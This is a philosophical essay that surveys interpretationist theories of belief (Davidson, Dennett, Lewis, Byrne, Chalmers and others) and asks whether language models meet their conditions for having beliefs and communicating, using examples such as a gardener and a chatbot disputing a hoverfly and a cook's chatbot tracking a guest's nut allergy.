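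| The person reacts to the object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each reacts to the other's reaction | Only to the words | In part, since the model can't look again | Yes | Yes |
| Each can treat the other as mistaken | Outwardly, but the model relies on her reports | Outwardly, from one view | Outwardly, with new views on request | Outwardly, with checks of its own |

The last row includes the word "outwardly" because it is still disputed whether the model takes anyone to be mistaken. An observer would see the model contradict people and give way to them, but that behavior doesn't settle the question.

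### Stripes or wings

Davidson required a child and her teacher to sort things alike from the start. A gardener who groups a hoverfly with wasps and a chatbot that groups it with flies don't sort alike, but they can still argue because each grouping makes sense to the other. Once someone mentions the wings, the gardener can see that they matter, and the chatbot can explain that the stripes fool birds too. They need enough overlap for one to make sense of the other's mistake.

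There is some reason to expect this overlap, because models learn about pictures largely from captions that people wrote, so training pushes them towards our categories. But a model can agree with us for the wrong reason. In the photographs people share, hoverflies might nearly always be on flowers, and wasps might often be on jam. A model that had learned to tell flowers from jam would correct the gardener successfully until a wasp landed on the fennel. She would find this out as she would with a person, by trying an unusual case.

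Quandt imagines a vacuum cleaner that reports "dirt" whenever it inhales something, whether soil, crumbs or fur. Quandt argues that even a more sensitive machine with more precise reports would lack the concept of dirt, which depends on other concepts such as cleanliness and the difference between indoors and outdoors. A language model can at least produce the related sentences. It can explain that wasps sting and hoverflies don't, and why a gardener might want hoverflies near her beans. By Davidson's holism, it is a far better candidate for having thoughts than the vacuum cleaner.

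### The wrong word or the wrong insect?

Perhaps the gardener calls anything striped that buzzes a "wasp" and has made no mistake about the insect. To treat her as mistaken, the model has to choose between correcting what she believes and reinterpreting what she means, as Karla's interpreter did on the roof.

Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, an article in Czech, argues that a model could do something like this without having any intentions. He uses an example that Davidson made famous, in which Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson held that her words mean what she intends her hearers to understand, provided they do understand it, whatever the dictionary says. Koťátko imagines her joining a conversation about a poem. A language model could assign a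 very low probability to "derangement" and "epitaphs" in that context, find probable words, pick the two that most resemble hers, and reply as if she had used them. Koťátko offers no experiment, though a reviewer of the article reported that GPT-4.5 tended to go along with the speaker and DeepSeek R1 tended to stick to the conventions.

Koťátko also thinks that Davidson overstated the role of intentions in human speech. In a second example, Pavel tells Karel that the Roman poet Martial wrote excellent epigrams. Pavel means that, but he knows that Karel confuses epigrams with epitaphs and hopes that Karel will misunderstand him and amuse the company. Pavel intends to say one thing and intends Karel to understand another, but his sentence still has a clear meaning. Other speakers may have no definite intention. Mrs Malaprop, for example, may only want to join in and sound learned. Koťátko says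 that much ordinary talk is automatic, with one sentence prompting the next because similar sentences have been well received before.

People do sometimes chat on autopilot, so we can't disqualify a model just because no intention lies behind a particular sentence. But Davidson required speakers to be capable of intentions, not to have one behind every sentence. Someone chatting on autopilot can usually stop and explain what she meant, or admit that she meant nothing much.

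Koťátko's method of repair also works better for Mrs Malaprop than for the gardener. "Epitaphs" stands out in a discussion of a poem, but "wasp" is a likely word to follow "fennel". A model can't tell from word probabilities whether the gardener has misjudged the insect or uses "wasp" more broadly than most people do. To find out, it would have to ask whether she would call the striped fly on the compost heap a wasp too, or watch how she reacts to it. In this case the third corner of the triangle supplies evidence that the text doesn't.

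Koťátko expects everyday practice to settle the debate about whether models make assertions. As people question chatbots, dispute their answers and weigh their reasons, it will come to seem absurd to deny that chatbots assert things. "Assertion" is an ordinary word, unlike "arthritis", a technical term on which laymen defer to experts, so philosophers who objected would be objecting to ordinary language. Koťátko may be right about how people will use the word, but on the interpreter thesis a community's habits of speech don't settle who has beliefs.

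### Starting again every time

Suppose the gardener is right about the next insect. She catches it and shows the camera its four wings, and the model withdraws its claim that the insect was a hoverfly. The next day she opens a new conversation, and the model makes the same mistake.

Such cases lead Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, to distinguish sensitivity to norms from responsibility under them. Leighton holds that models are sensitive to norms and take part in linguistic practice, because they respond suitably to what people say, repair misunderstandings and accept correction. In an invented exchange, a user asks what Paris is known for, is told about the Eiffel Tower, explains that she meant Paris, Texas, and gets an answer about the right town. But a responsible speaker treats her claims as commitments, and feels some pressure to defend or withdraw them when they conflict. Leighton finds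 nothing like this in present models, whose corrections last only as long as the conversation. Leighton doesn't think stored notes from earlier conversations change this, because the notes are only more text that affects the next reply, and the model doesn't treat contradicting them as contradicting itself.

Corrections may not need to last for triangulation, though. A woman with severe amnesia can argue about whether an insect is a wasp, look at its wings and change her mind. She is still communicating, even if she forgets the conversation by evening. Fixed parameters are therefore no reason to deny that a model triangulates during a conversation. But the woman learned the word "wasp" before she lost her memory. A child who forgot each lesson overnight would never learn it, so a model with fixed parameters must already have whatever concepts it uses.

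In an example from Astapova-Vyazmina, Davidson and his friends have a running joke of saying "Good evening" in the morning. Astapova-Vyazmina says that a language model would need the rules explained, while a person would understand at once. Yet in the same example, a new friend is surprised by the greeting, and the others have to explain it to him. A model could also play along after one explanation, but only the friend would still know the joke a week later.

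Training on captioned photographs is the best candidate for supplying the history that conversations can't. Someone sees a hoverfly, photographs it and writes "hoverfly" underneath, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that it connects such pictures with the word. The photographer and the model have both reacted to the insect, and the model has adjusted to the photographer's reaction. But the photographer never finds out how the model reacted, much as a teacher in a film might smile at the right moments but can't hear the child who is learning to say "table" from it.

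A model is therefore lastingly changed by people who don't respond to it, while the people who do respond leave no lasting change. Davidson never considered a learner with such a split history, and his remark that a history may lead back to triangulation "indirectly" doesn't settle whether the two halves together amount to triangulation. On Montminy's moderate view they don't have to, because the ability to triangulate is enough. A model that can argue with the gardener over a live camera seems to have at least the outward form of that ability. On Davidson's stricter view, Swampman needed only time to acquire a history, but a model with fixed parameters and no stored notes carries nothing from one conversation to the next.

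Developers can also train a later model on an earlier one's conversations, which would join the two halves. Whether the model that learns is the same one that talked to the gardener depends on what she was talking to.

### Settling on a name

The chatbot imagined so far asks about antennae and requests a better view, but real chatbots have often been worse at this. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used conversation logs to classify what people and models did to make sure they understood each other. The models were a third as likely as people to begin a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. When such efforts failed early, the conversation was more likely to break down later.

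People also adapt to each other's descriptions. In an experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), one person described twelve abstract figures so that a partner who couldn't see her cards could put his own in the same order. Over six rounds, the speakers went from about 41 words per figure to about 8, because each pair settled on short names for the figures. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi, 2024) tested models that accept images on a similar game. Some of the models followed a partner whose descriptions grew shorter, but they did not shorten their own unprompted. Only some, including GPT-4, did so after heavy-handed instructions.

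These results concern the third condition, and they are mixed. A model that understands a partner's new shorthand is adjusting to the partner's reactions to the pictures, but a model that keeps giving the full description is not using what the partner has already shown she understands. Still, the studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and a developer could train a model to ask more questions. The studies also mostly measured how models behave without being asked, while the conditions for triangulation concern what a model can do.

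Quandt thought a broader kind of evidence could count against the theory of triangulation. If designs based on rival theories that reduce thought or language to something simpler kept succeeding, researchers might rightly discard triangulation. Language models have succeeded at a great deal, though no one designed them to triangulate. But Quandt was concerned with machines that act together with people in open-ended situations, where the failure to ask what someone means is the sort of weakness the theory predicts.

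### Closing the tab

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present models aren't cooperative speakers because they lack discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. If you treat me this way in a joint project, fairness requires me to treat you the same way. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for the gardener, she would owe it the same. But she can close the tab in the middle of its answer without owing it an apology, whereas walking away from a person in mid-sentence would be rude. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for her, and also concludes that it can't make assertions in the way people do.

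The next step bears on the fourth condition. To have the concept of winning at chess, you have to know that players aim to win and let that guide your moves, as well as being able to tell which final positions are wins. Almotahari, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, says the same of truth. Someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to aim at truth when telling people things, and this takes discursive respect. A violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play and needs only to recover, but a model would need to gain something it has never had. If this is right, present models don't understand truth, so they can't really treat the gardener as mistaken, however many cameras they have.

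The argument is weakest where it infers from the closed tab that the chatbot lacks respect. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to weigh something and act on it, which doesn't mention being owed anything. The gardener may owe the chatbot nothing because she can't leave it worse off, not because it failed to take her goal into account. Almotahari replies that a state which imposes no duty on others can't do what respect does in conversation. But respect both helps to get the right answer to the person who asked and gives her a duty in return, and a model could conceivably do the first without the second. Almotahari allows something similar in the other direction, since an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none back.

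Davidson's fourth condition also requires less than cooperation. A barrister and a hostile witness who argue about whether a knife was on the table have little concern for each other's goals, but each thinks the other is wrong about the same knife. Almotahari would answer that such exchanges are possible only because people generally cooperate. Davidson could agree and still say that what the two need in the courtroom is the idea of a mistake. Almotahari also leaves open that models have beliefs, including knowledge of the world, but Davidson would not attribute beliefs to anything that lacks a grasp of error.

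### Models on their own

Nothing in the four conditions requires one of the parties to be human, and researchers have let models talk among themselves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) set up groups of 24 to 200 agents running on language models. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a list. The pair gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could draw on only a few of its own recent encounters and wasn't told that it belonged to a group, but whole groups still came to use one name.

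This is a convention, and it arose because the agents reacted to each other. But the letter didn't name anything. The agents could fail to choose the same letter, but unlike Verheggen's berry-pickers, they had no shared object to disagree or be wrong about.

Adding an object isn't enough by itself. In other experiments, one neural network sees a picture and sends a symbol, which a second network must use to choose the right picture. These are not language models, and they invent their own use of the symbols as they learn. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that the pairs succeeded because their representations of the pictures had become almost perfectly aligned, yet those representations did not capture what kinds of things the pictures showed. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the networks had a word for dogs, when they had agreed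 on some other feature of the images.

Two software agents working on the same code would come closer to Davidson's triangle. One reports that the leap-year bug is in the calendar, the other that it is in the clock, and a test shows which of them is wrong. The code they share can prove either of them wrong, and each changes its account because of what the other reports. If the agents wrote to each other in English, a person could follow the dispute. If they developed their own shorthand, she could still watch which parts of the code they opened when they used it, as the castaway watched Karla and the rain. Davidson would count their exchanges as thought only if she could eventually make sense of them.

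## What do less demanding forms of interpretationism say about language models?

A programmer who can't read the two agents' shorthand may still find one of them easy to predict. If she supposes that it thinks the bug is in the clock and wants to fix it, she can guess which file it will open next. Davidson would need to know much more before he called this thinking. Daniel Dennett held that if guesses like hers succeed reliably in many situations, the agent really believes that the bug is in the clock.

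Dennett and several other philosophers link belief to interpretation without requiring that a believer have a language, the concept of belief or anyone to talk to. A language model can meet their conditions more easily than Davidson's. The main objection to these views is that too many other things can also meet the conditions.

### Predicting what an alarm clock will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances. If you take the physical stance, you work from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when he predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. If you take the design stance, you assume that the thing will work as designed. This lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the prediction fails if someone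 fills the clock with liquid helium, and then you have to go back to the physical stance.

To take the intentional stance toward something, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett's interpreter starts by crediting a system with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has given it a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, which mostly appeals to true beliefs. For example, someone who thinks there is a snake on a barstool is usually right that she is in a bar and that she seems to see a snake. So Dennett's interpreter, like Davidson's, will find that believers are mostly right.

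For Dennett, a believer is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" on the assumption that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. He thought that whether a system is a believer is an objective matter, because adopting a predictive strategy doesn't make it work. If horoscopes predicted some people's futures, those people would form a class worth studying, but as far as anyone knows there are no such people.

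Dennett agreed that language makes some attitudes possible. Someone without words for them could hardly want a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But he thought that putting our attitudes into words often makes them more exact than they were, as when a customer orders baked beans and is asked, "How many?" On his view, beliefs that match a particular sentence are a special case and may be a poor guide to the rest. Davidson asked whether Malcolm's dog thought of the oak as an oak or as the oldest tree in sight. Dennett's view suggests that the dog need not have had any belief as exact as either.

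Suppose that a cook tells a text-only chatbot that one of her dinner guests can't eat nuts, and then spends an hour asking it about wine, chairs and oven temperatures. If we assume that the chatbot believes the guest can't eat nuts and that it wants the dinner to go well, we can predict that it will object if the cook suggests marzipan and ask what is in the pesto. In practice, we could not derive these predictions from the model's billions of parameters. Knowing that its developers designed it to be helpful would not help much either, unless we also kept track of what the cook had told it. By Dennett's test, the chatbot is a good candidate for a believer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but works less well for early models. It adds that a sceptic could accept all its results and still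 deny that the models believe anything.

The chatbot's desires are harder to identify. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires a thing ought to have, and for people he began with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. None of these obviously suits a chatbot, so the interpreter has to infer its desires from what its developers built it to do and what the cook asks it to do.

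### Karl and the rabbit

David Lewis's version does not depend on anybody's predictions. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis supposed that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked what these facts settle about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. His question, in a passage that Byrne quotes, was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how we could find them out.

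Lewis answered that Karl has whatever attitudes best fit the physical facts, judged by a few principles. Karl should turn out to believe and want roughly what someone with his history ought to. His attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does, and if he speaks, his words should normally express his beliefs. A creature that never spoke could still satisfy the principles about history and reasons.

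To have thoughts, a system needs some assignment of beliefs and desires that satisfies these principles well. Lewis lets the assignment depend on everything inside the system and everything in its past. Two chatbots that gave the same replies could therefore have different beliefs if they produced those replies in different ways.

Byrne denies that Lewis is an interpretationist, because nothing in Lewis's account depends on what an interpreter would conclude. In Byrne's own formulation, a system has a belief if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute it. Byrne calls an interpreter who works as Dennett's does the Homely Interpreter. She judges the system as people ordinarily judge one another, but never loses concentration or misapplies the rules. So whether she would attribute a belief about nuts to the cook's chatbot depends on whether ordinary practice treats being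 a program as a reason not to, and ordinary practice may not have settled that. Because Byrne's interpreter is an idealisation of people as they actually are, chatbots would not become believers just because our grandchildren all came to speak of them that way.

Byrne stated the thesis in order to reject it. One of his objections concerns a walker who glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, thinks "a rabbit", shows no sign of seeing it and soon forgets. The walker believed that there was a rabbit ahead, and would have told a hunter about it a moment later. But an interpreter who sees only what the walker actually does has no reason to think so. The interpreter would need to know what the walker would have done in other circumstances, and ordinary interpreters know far too little about that.

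A chatbot is easier to interpret than a person. If the cook never mentions pudding, a researcher can copy the conversation and continue it in as many ways as she likes, suggesting marzipan in one copy and satay sauce in another. Byrne's objection still counts against interpretationism as a thesis about all believers, since that thesis has to be true of walkers too. But chatbots come closer than people do to being open to an interpreter, which is curious given how doubtful it is that they have beliefs.

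### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that one way models use words is evidence that they have attitudes.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, and the writer Ted Chiang compared prompting one to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling what comes next. Lederman and Mahowald begin with their own version of this view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a model passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its text can have only derived meaning. They argue that even sentences nobody has written before can have derived meaning. For example, a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data might print "Plato was born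 in 1564". The sentence is false, but it means something because both the words and the way they fit together come from people.

New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 chose the name "Marion Starlight" and wrote that this person was born in the 18th century, took part in the French Revolution and the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody in the training data had used it for him, the name can't have inherited that reference from earlier uses. The problem is sharper when a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to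 manage this, based on related experiments.

If the model has no intentions, a new name must get its reference from somebody else's intentions, and they consider whose. The people who rated the model's answers in training are poor candidates, because models without that training can probably do the task too. The developers might have had a general intention that covered whatever the model would write, just as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has yet thought about. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred to anything. The user might have intended the name to stand for whoever fitted the description. But a program that generated random prompts could produce the same request, and the reply would seem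 just as meaningful.

The suggestion Lederman and Mahowald take most seriously is that readers supply the reference of a model's words. The problem is that readers can also make sense of marks that don't refer to anything, such as a sentence about Shakespeare that the wind has blown into the sand. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that the right interpretation is the one that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. This excludes the marks in the sand, since nobody can learn anything from them. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that croaks only on nights before rain and sounds as if it were saying "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frog, but it isn't speaking English.

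On a standard theory of names, a person introduces a new name by intending to use it for somebody. If the model intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, that would solve the problem, which Lederman and Mahowald take as some evidence that models have attitudes. They are also somewhat sympathetic to a different solution, on which most of a model's text has derived meaning but its new names refer to nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that all of the model's text is meaningless, including the new names.

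The argument from Marion Starlight has a gap, because a defender of the library view could count the name's reference as derived. Suppose a hospital uses software that replaces the names in medical records with invented ones before researchers read them. If the software changes a patient's name to "Anna Field" throughout her notes, the new name seems to refer to her because it stands where her own name stood, although nobody chose it and the software intends nothing. Some process inside the model may have connected "Marion Starlight" in a similar way to what people had written about Robespierre. The parts of a picture that did not exist until the model drew it have no such connection, so the picture is better evidence.

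### When is an explanation good enough?

Lederman and Mahowald describe interpretationism as the view that a system has attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers, and how easy it is to use. It is easy to say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but you can't tell when the apple has this desire except by seeing it fall. If you say that someone buys coffee because she wants it, you can also predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow.

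Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. We can predict that it will describe Lu as someone who teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the model's parameters fully explain these answers, but nobody could use the parameters to predict them. We can predict most of them at once by supposing that the model has a belief about Lu. This helps even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. Interpretationists would say the model had no beliefs if it contradicted itself about everything. But they can tolerate some failures, as they do in people, whose beliefs don't explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue.

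Lederman and Mahowald warn against reading too much into this. On their account, a believer need not be conscious or intelligent, and on many views rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs.

### The board inside the model

Dennett and Davidson both thought that an interpreter need not look inside a subject's head. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look inside. They draw five conditions from the main theories of how inner states represent things. An inner state should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behavior, and take part in reasoning that makes sense by everyday standards. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and a selective process such as evolution should have given it this role. They argue that language models meet all five conditions.

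Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The model still tended to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the model's inner activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The probe might have worked out the board itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers altered the activity that seemed to stand for a particular square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

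Belief requires more than representation, since a map represents a town without believing anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the belief were true, so a believer must be able to act. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think a chatbot fails this condition because it acts only by producing text, since a person whose life consisted entirely of text could still have beliefs. Software agents provide stronger evidence, since they break a large task into parts, run tests and revise the plan when it fails.

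They also see reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, an agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and training may give models only shallow tendencies that a prompt can shift. The most serious reason, they think, is that a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour, which makes it unclear whether there is one consistent set of beliefs to attribute. They conclude that models have representations, but leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

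The doubt about who sets the goals seems the weakest of these. A junior programmer also gets her goals from other people, and we explain what she does by her desire to do as they ask. A software agent that abandons an approach after the tenth failed test comes a little closer to wanting something than Davidson's chess program does, though the failures may have no effect on its next session.

### Going the whole hog

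Goldstein and Levinstein start with theories of belief and check whether models satisfy them. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start with what anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then infer other attitudes from these abilities, since something that answers a question, for example, presumably has beliefs about the answer and wants to give it. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They say the argument does not assume any theory that identifies mental states by their function.

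Davidson used a similar connection to reach the opposite conclusion about the chess computer. He held that it doesn't want to win and so doesn't really play. Someone could accept the connection but infer from the computer's playing that it does want to win. Likewise, both sides can agree that answering questions requires beliefs. They disagree about whether it is more certain that ChatGPT answers questions or that it has no beliefs.

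Cappelen and Dever deny that people who say ChatGPT understands questions are speaking loosely or pretending. They also criticise two common reasons for scepticism. Some critics infer from the fact that a model completes text that it *just* completes text, which is like arguing that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton. Others treat a model's odd mistakes as evidence that it has no mind, but children also make up answers and walk away mid-conversation, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

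Davidson's doubts are of neither kind. If he is right that good replies don't show whose understanding lies behind them, then people who say "ChatGPT answered my question" are claiming more than anyone has observed.

### Beliefs and quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models we interact with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets us talk about them without settling the dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, meaning that the interpretation makes sense of what the system does and helps to predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Dennett would call this a belief, whereas Chalmers leaves open whether it is one. The cook's chatbot quasi-believes that her guest can't eat nuts, and knowing this is enough if she only wants to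 predict whether it will object to the marzipan.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't seem to be one of degree. But ELIZA doesn't seem curious for long. If it wanted to know about your mother, it would use what you had already told it about her, but it mostly turns your words back into questions. So this interpretation doesn't meet Chalmers's definition, which requires it to hold over a wide range of cases.

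Congdon also thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. Dennett would consider the question settled once the predictions had succeeded. For Davidson, a quasi-belief that the guest can't eat nuts would be a belief only if the chatbot also met his conditions.

### The thermostat and the stored replies

Dennett himself pointed out that the intentional stance works on clams, apple trees, thermostats and even lightning. Described this way, clams won't open until they are convinced that a danger has passed. Apple trees blossom when they conclude that it is spring, so growers in places with late storms should plant cautious ones. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked.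 A critic may well think that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs is wrong about what beliefs are.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, applies this objection to AI. From the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to survey the flat and clean it. DeVita thinks these descriptions can explain what the machines do without being true of them, because words like "know" and "want" imply the psychology of living things. DeVita finds quasi-beliefs little better. They avoid the false implication, but the resulting explanations are psychological "in name only" and may miss states that models have and people don't.

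DeVita proposes to describe models with "cognitive graphs" instead. In the simplest graph, a query draws on part of the system's information and leads to an output. The graph of a belief-like state adds a number between 0 and 1 for the system's certainty, and the graph of a desire-like state adds a ranking of possible outputs. This vocabulary doesn't suggest that a model has a mind like ours. But Keeling and Street argued that we have no reliable way to find out how certain a model is, and the simplest graph describes Davidson's flight timetable as well as it describes a chatbot. To distinguish the two, we would have to say how the answer to one question constrains the answers to others, which is much of what attributing beliefs was supposed to do.

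Interpretationists can reply that belief comes in degrees. Dennett imagined giving a thermostat more and more ways of sensing its room and acting on it. A simple thermostat's states could just as easily be about the water level in a tank if someone attached it to a different device. As it gains connections, its states fit fewer situations, and it makes more sense to say that they are about this particular room. Dennett saw no particular moment at which it would become a real believer.

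Another reply is that we should attribute beliefs only when they explain something that a simpler account doesn't. We can explain a thermostat by saying that a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a switch, which is as accurate and as easy to use as an explanation in terms of beliefs. Jonathan Bennett makes a related point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and no others. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The cook's chatbot is more like this animal than like the thermostat. It might object to marzipan, to satay sauce or to a French recipe that calls for *noix*, and the simplest account of what these objections share is that it takes the guest to be unable to eat nuts.

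A machine that looks up stored replies is a harder case. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined one whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever you typed, the machine would find a conversation that began the way yours had and print its next line. Block thought all the intelligence it showed would be its programmers'.

Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA has no attitudes because we can predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, better by treating it as a table of stored replies. This reason doesn't apply to Block's machine, because its table would be too large for anyone to use for prediction and it wouldn't make ELIZA's mistakes. By Lederman and Mahowald's standards, beliefs would explain the machine's behaviour well. An interpretationist could accept that it has beliefs, or limit how a believer may produce its behaviour. Lewis's view leaves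 room for such a limit, since the table is one of the physical facts. Byrne would let the ideal interpreter know about the table if it mattered, as he would let her know about Peacocke's computer on Mars.

This limit need not exclude language models. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. No model could store them all, so it must produce most of its replies without looking them up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on sums in which the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. At first it memorised the examples and did badly on new sums. Later it learned to add by moving around a circle, which also worked for new sums, and then it lost the memorised answers. So a network can start out rather like Block's table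 and turn into something else, but finding out which kind of process produced a particular reply takes research.

### Where Davidson disagrees

Davidson could accept much of this, including that thinking comes in degrees. But he held that nothing can have beliefs without the concept of belief. Dennett rejects this premise, since his interpreter considers only what a system has had a chance to learn and what matters to it. On his view, a clam can believe that there is danger nearby without having any idea of a mistake.

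Davidson also held that nothing settles what a solitary creature's responses are about. Lewis would reply that the physical facts settle it, with or without a second creature. On Byrne's formulation, it is enough that an interpreter would attribute the belief if there were one. Byrne calls Davidson's conclusion "truly extraordinary", because it seems to imply that if nobody ever overheard Byrne saying "chair", nothing would settle what the word referred to. Davidson could answer that Byrne has talked to people about other things. But he could not answer that an interpreter *would* have taken the word to refer to chairs, since, as Byrne points out, that would make the second creature unnecessary.

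Davidson's third premise is that a believer must have a history of interacting with the things around it. Dennett's test has no such requirement, so Swampman would pass it on the day lightning created him. Lewis considers a person's history when he asks what they believe, but that is not the same as requiring a particular kind of history.

| View | What a system must do to have beliefs | The cook's text-only chatbot |
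|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Behave as the intentional stance predicts, reliably and in many cases | Passes if the predictions keep succeeding |
| Lewis | Have an assignment of attitudes that fits all the physical facts well | Probably passes, though its desires are unclear |
| Byrne's formulation | Be such that an ideal interpreter would attribute beliefs to it | Depends on whether she counts being a program against it |
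| Lederman and Mahowald | Behave in ways that attitudes explain accurately, widely and simply | Passes unless its answers are too inconsistent |
| Davidson | Have the concept of belief, communicate with others, and have a history of dealings with things | May fail on all three |

Suppose the cook crosses nutmeg off her shopping list because of its name. The chatbot tells her that nutmeg is a seed and that people who can't eat nuts can generally eat it. Dennett would count this as another successful prediction, since an agent that believed this and wanted the dinner to go well would correct her. Davidson might have predicted the same reply, but he would ask whether the chatbot took the cook to be mistaken, and whether it had any connection to nutmeg except through what people had written. The two could agree about every line the chatbot was likely to produce next and still disagree about whether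 it believed any of them.

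## Is there one consistent set of beliefs to attribute to a model?

Suppose we decide that the cook's chatbot believes her guest can't eat nuts. It isn't obvious what has this belief, because the same trained model may be answering thousands of other people at that moment, in conversations that don't mention the guest. One of those people may have asked it to play a chef who thinks nut allergies are a myth. If a single believer produced all these replies, it would be hard to say what it thought about nuts. Every form of interpretationism needs a pattern of behaviour stable enough to interpret, and whether there is one depends partly on which replies we group together.

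### What is the user talking to?

Chalmers reports that hundreds of people have written to him about an AI that they think emerged over weeks or months of conversation. He calls it Aura. They often say that Aura has beliefs and projects of its own. Congdon sets out four answers that Chalmers considers to the question of what these people are talking to:

| Candidate | Chalmers's verdict |
|---|---|
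| The model, meaning its trained parameters | No, because parameters are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them |
| The machine that runs the model | No, because one machine serves many users at once and a conversation can move between machines |
| A virtual instance, meaning one running copy of the model, whichever machines it uses over time | No, because a company can switch models during a conversation without seeming to destroy whatever the user was talking to |
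| A thread, meaning the series of running copies that handle one conversation | Yes |

Each copy in a thread receives the record of the conversation so far, and Chalmers compares this link to memory. On his account, the cook and the user with the sceptical chef are talking to different things, which can hold opposite beliefs about nuts just as two people can.

Congdon mostly agrees but doubts that threads are as unified as Chalmers supposes. Many models contain several sub-networks and send each fragment of text through only some of them. An engineer could also alternate between two companies' models from one fragment to the next, and Congdon expects the replies would stay coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of a single fragment, which the preceding text and the parameters produce together.

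An interpretationist need not follow him that far. The evidence for a belief about nuts is spread over an hour of talk about marzipan and pesto, so nobody could attribute that belief from one fragment. If two alternating models produced a conversation that made sense as the work of one believer, an interpreter who knew about the alternation could still treat it that way. Davidson didn't care what a thinker was made of, and his view doesn't obviously require the material to stay the same from one word to the next.

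The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the appearance of a lasting companion is an illusion. Successive steps of a conversation may run in data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, connected only by a written record. Birch compares this to one doctor taking over from another with the clinical notes, which don't make the two doctors one person.

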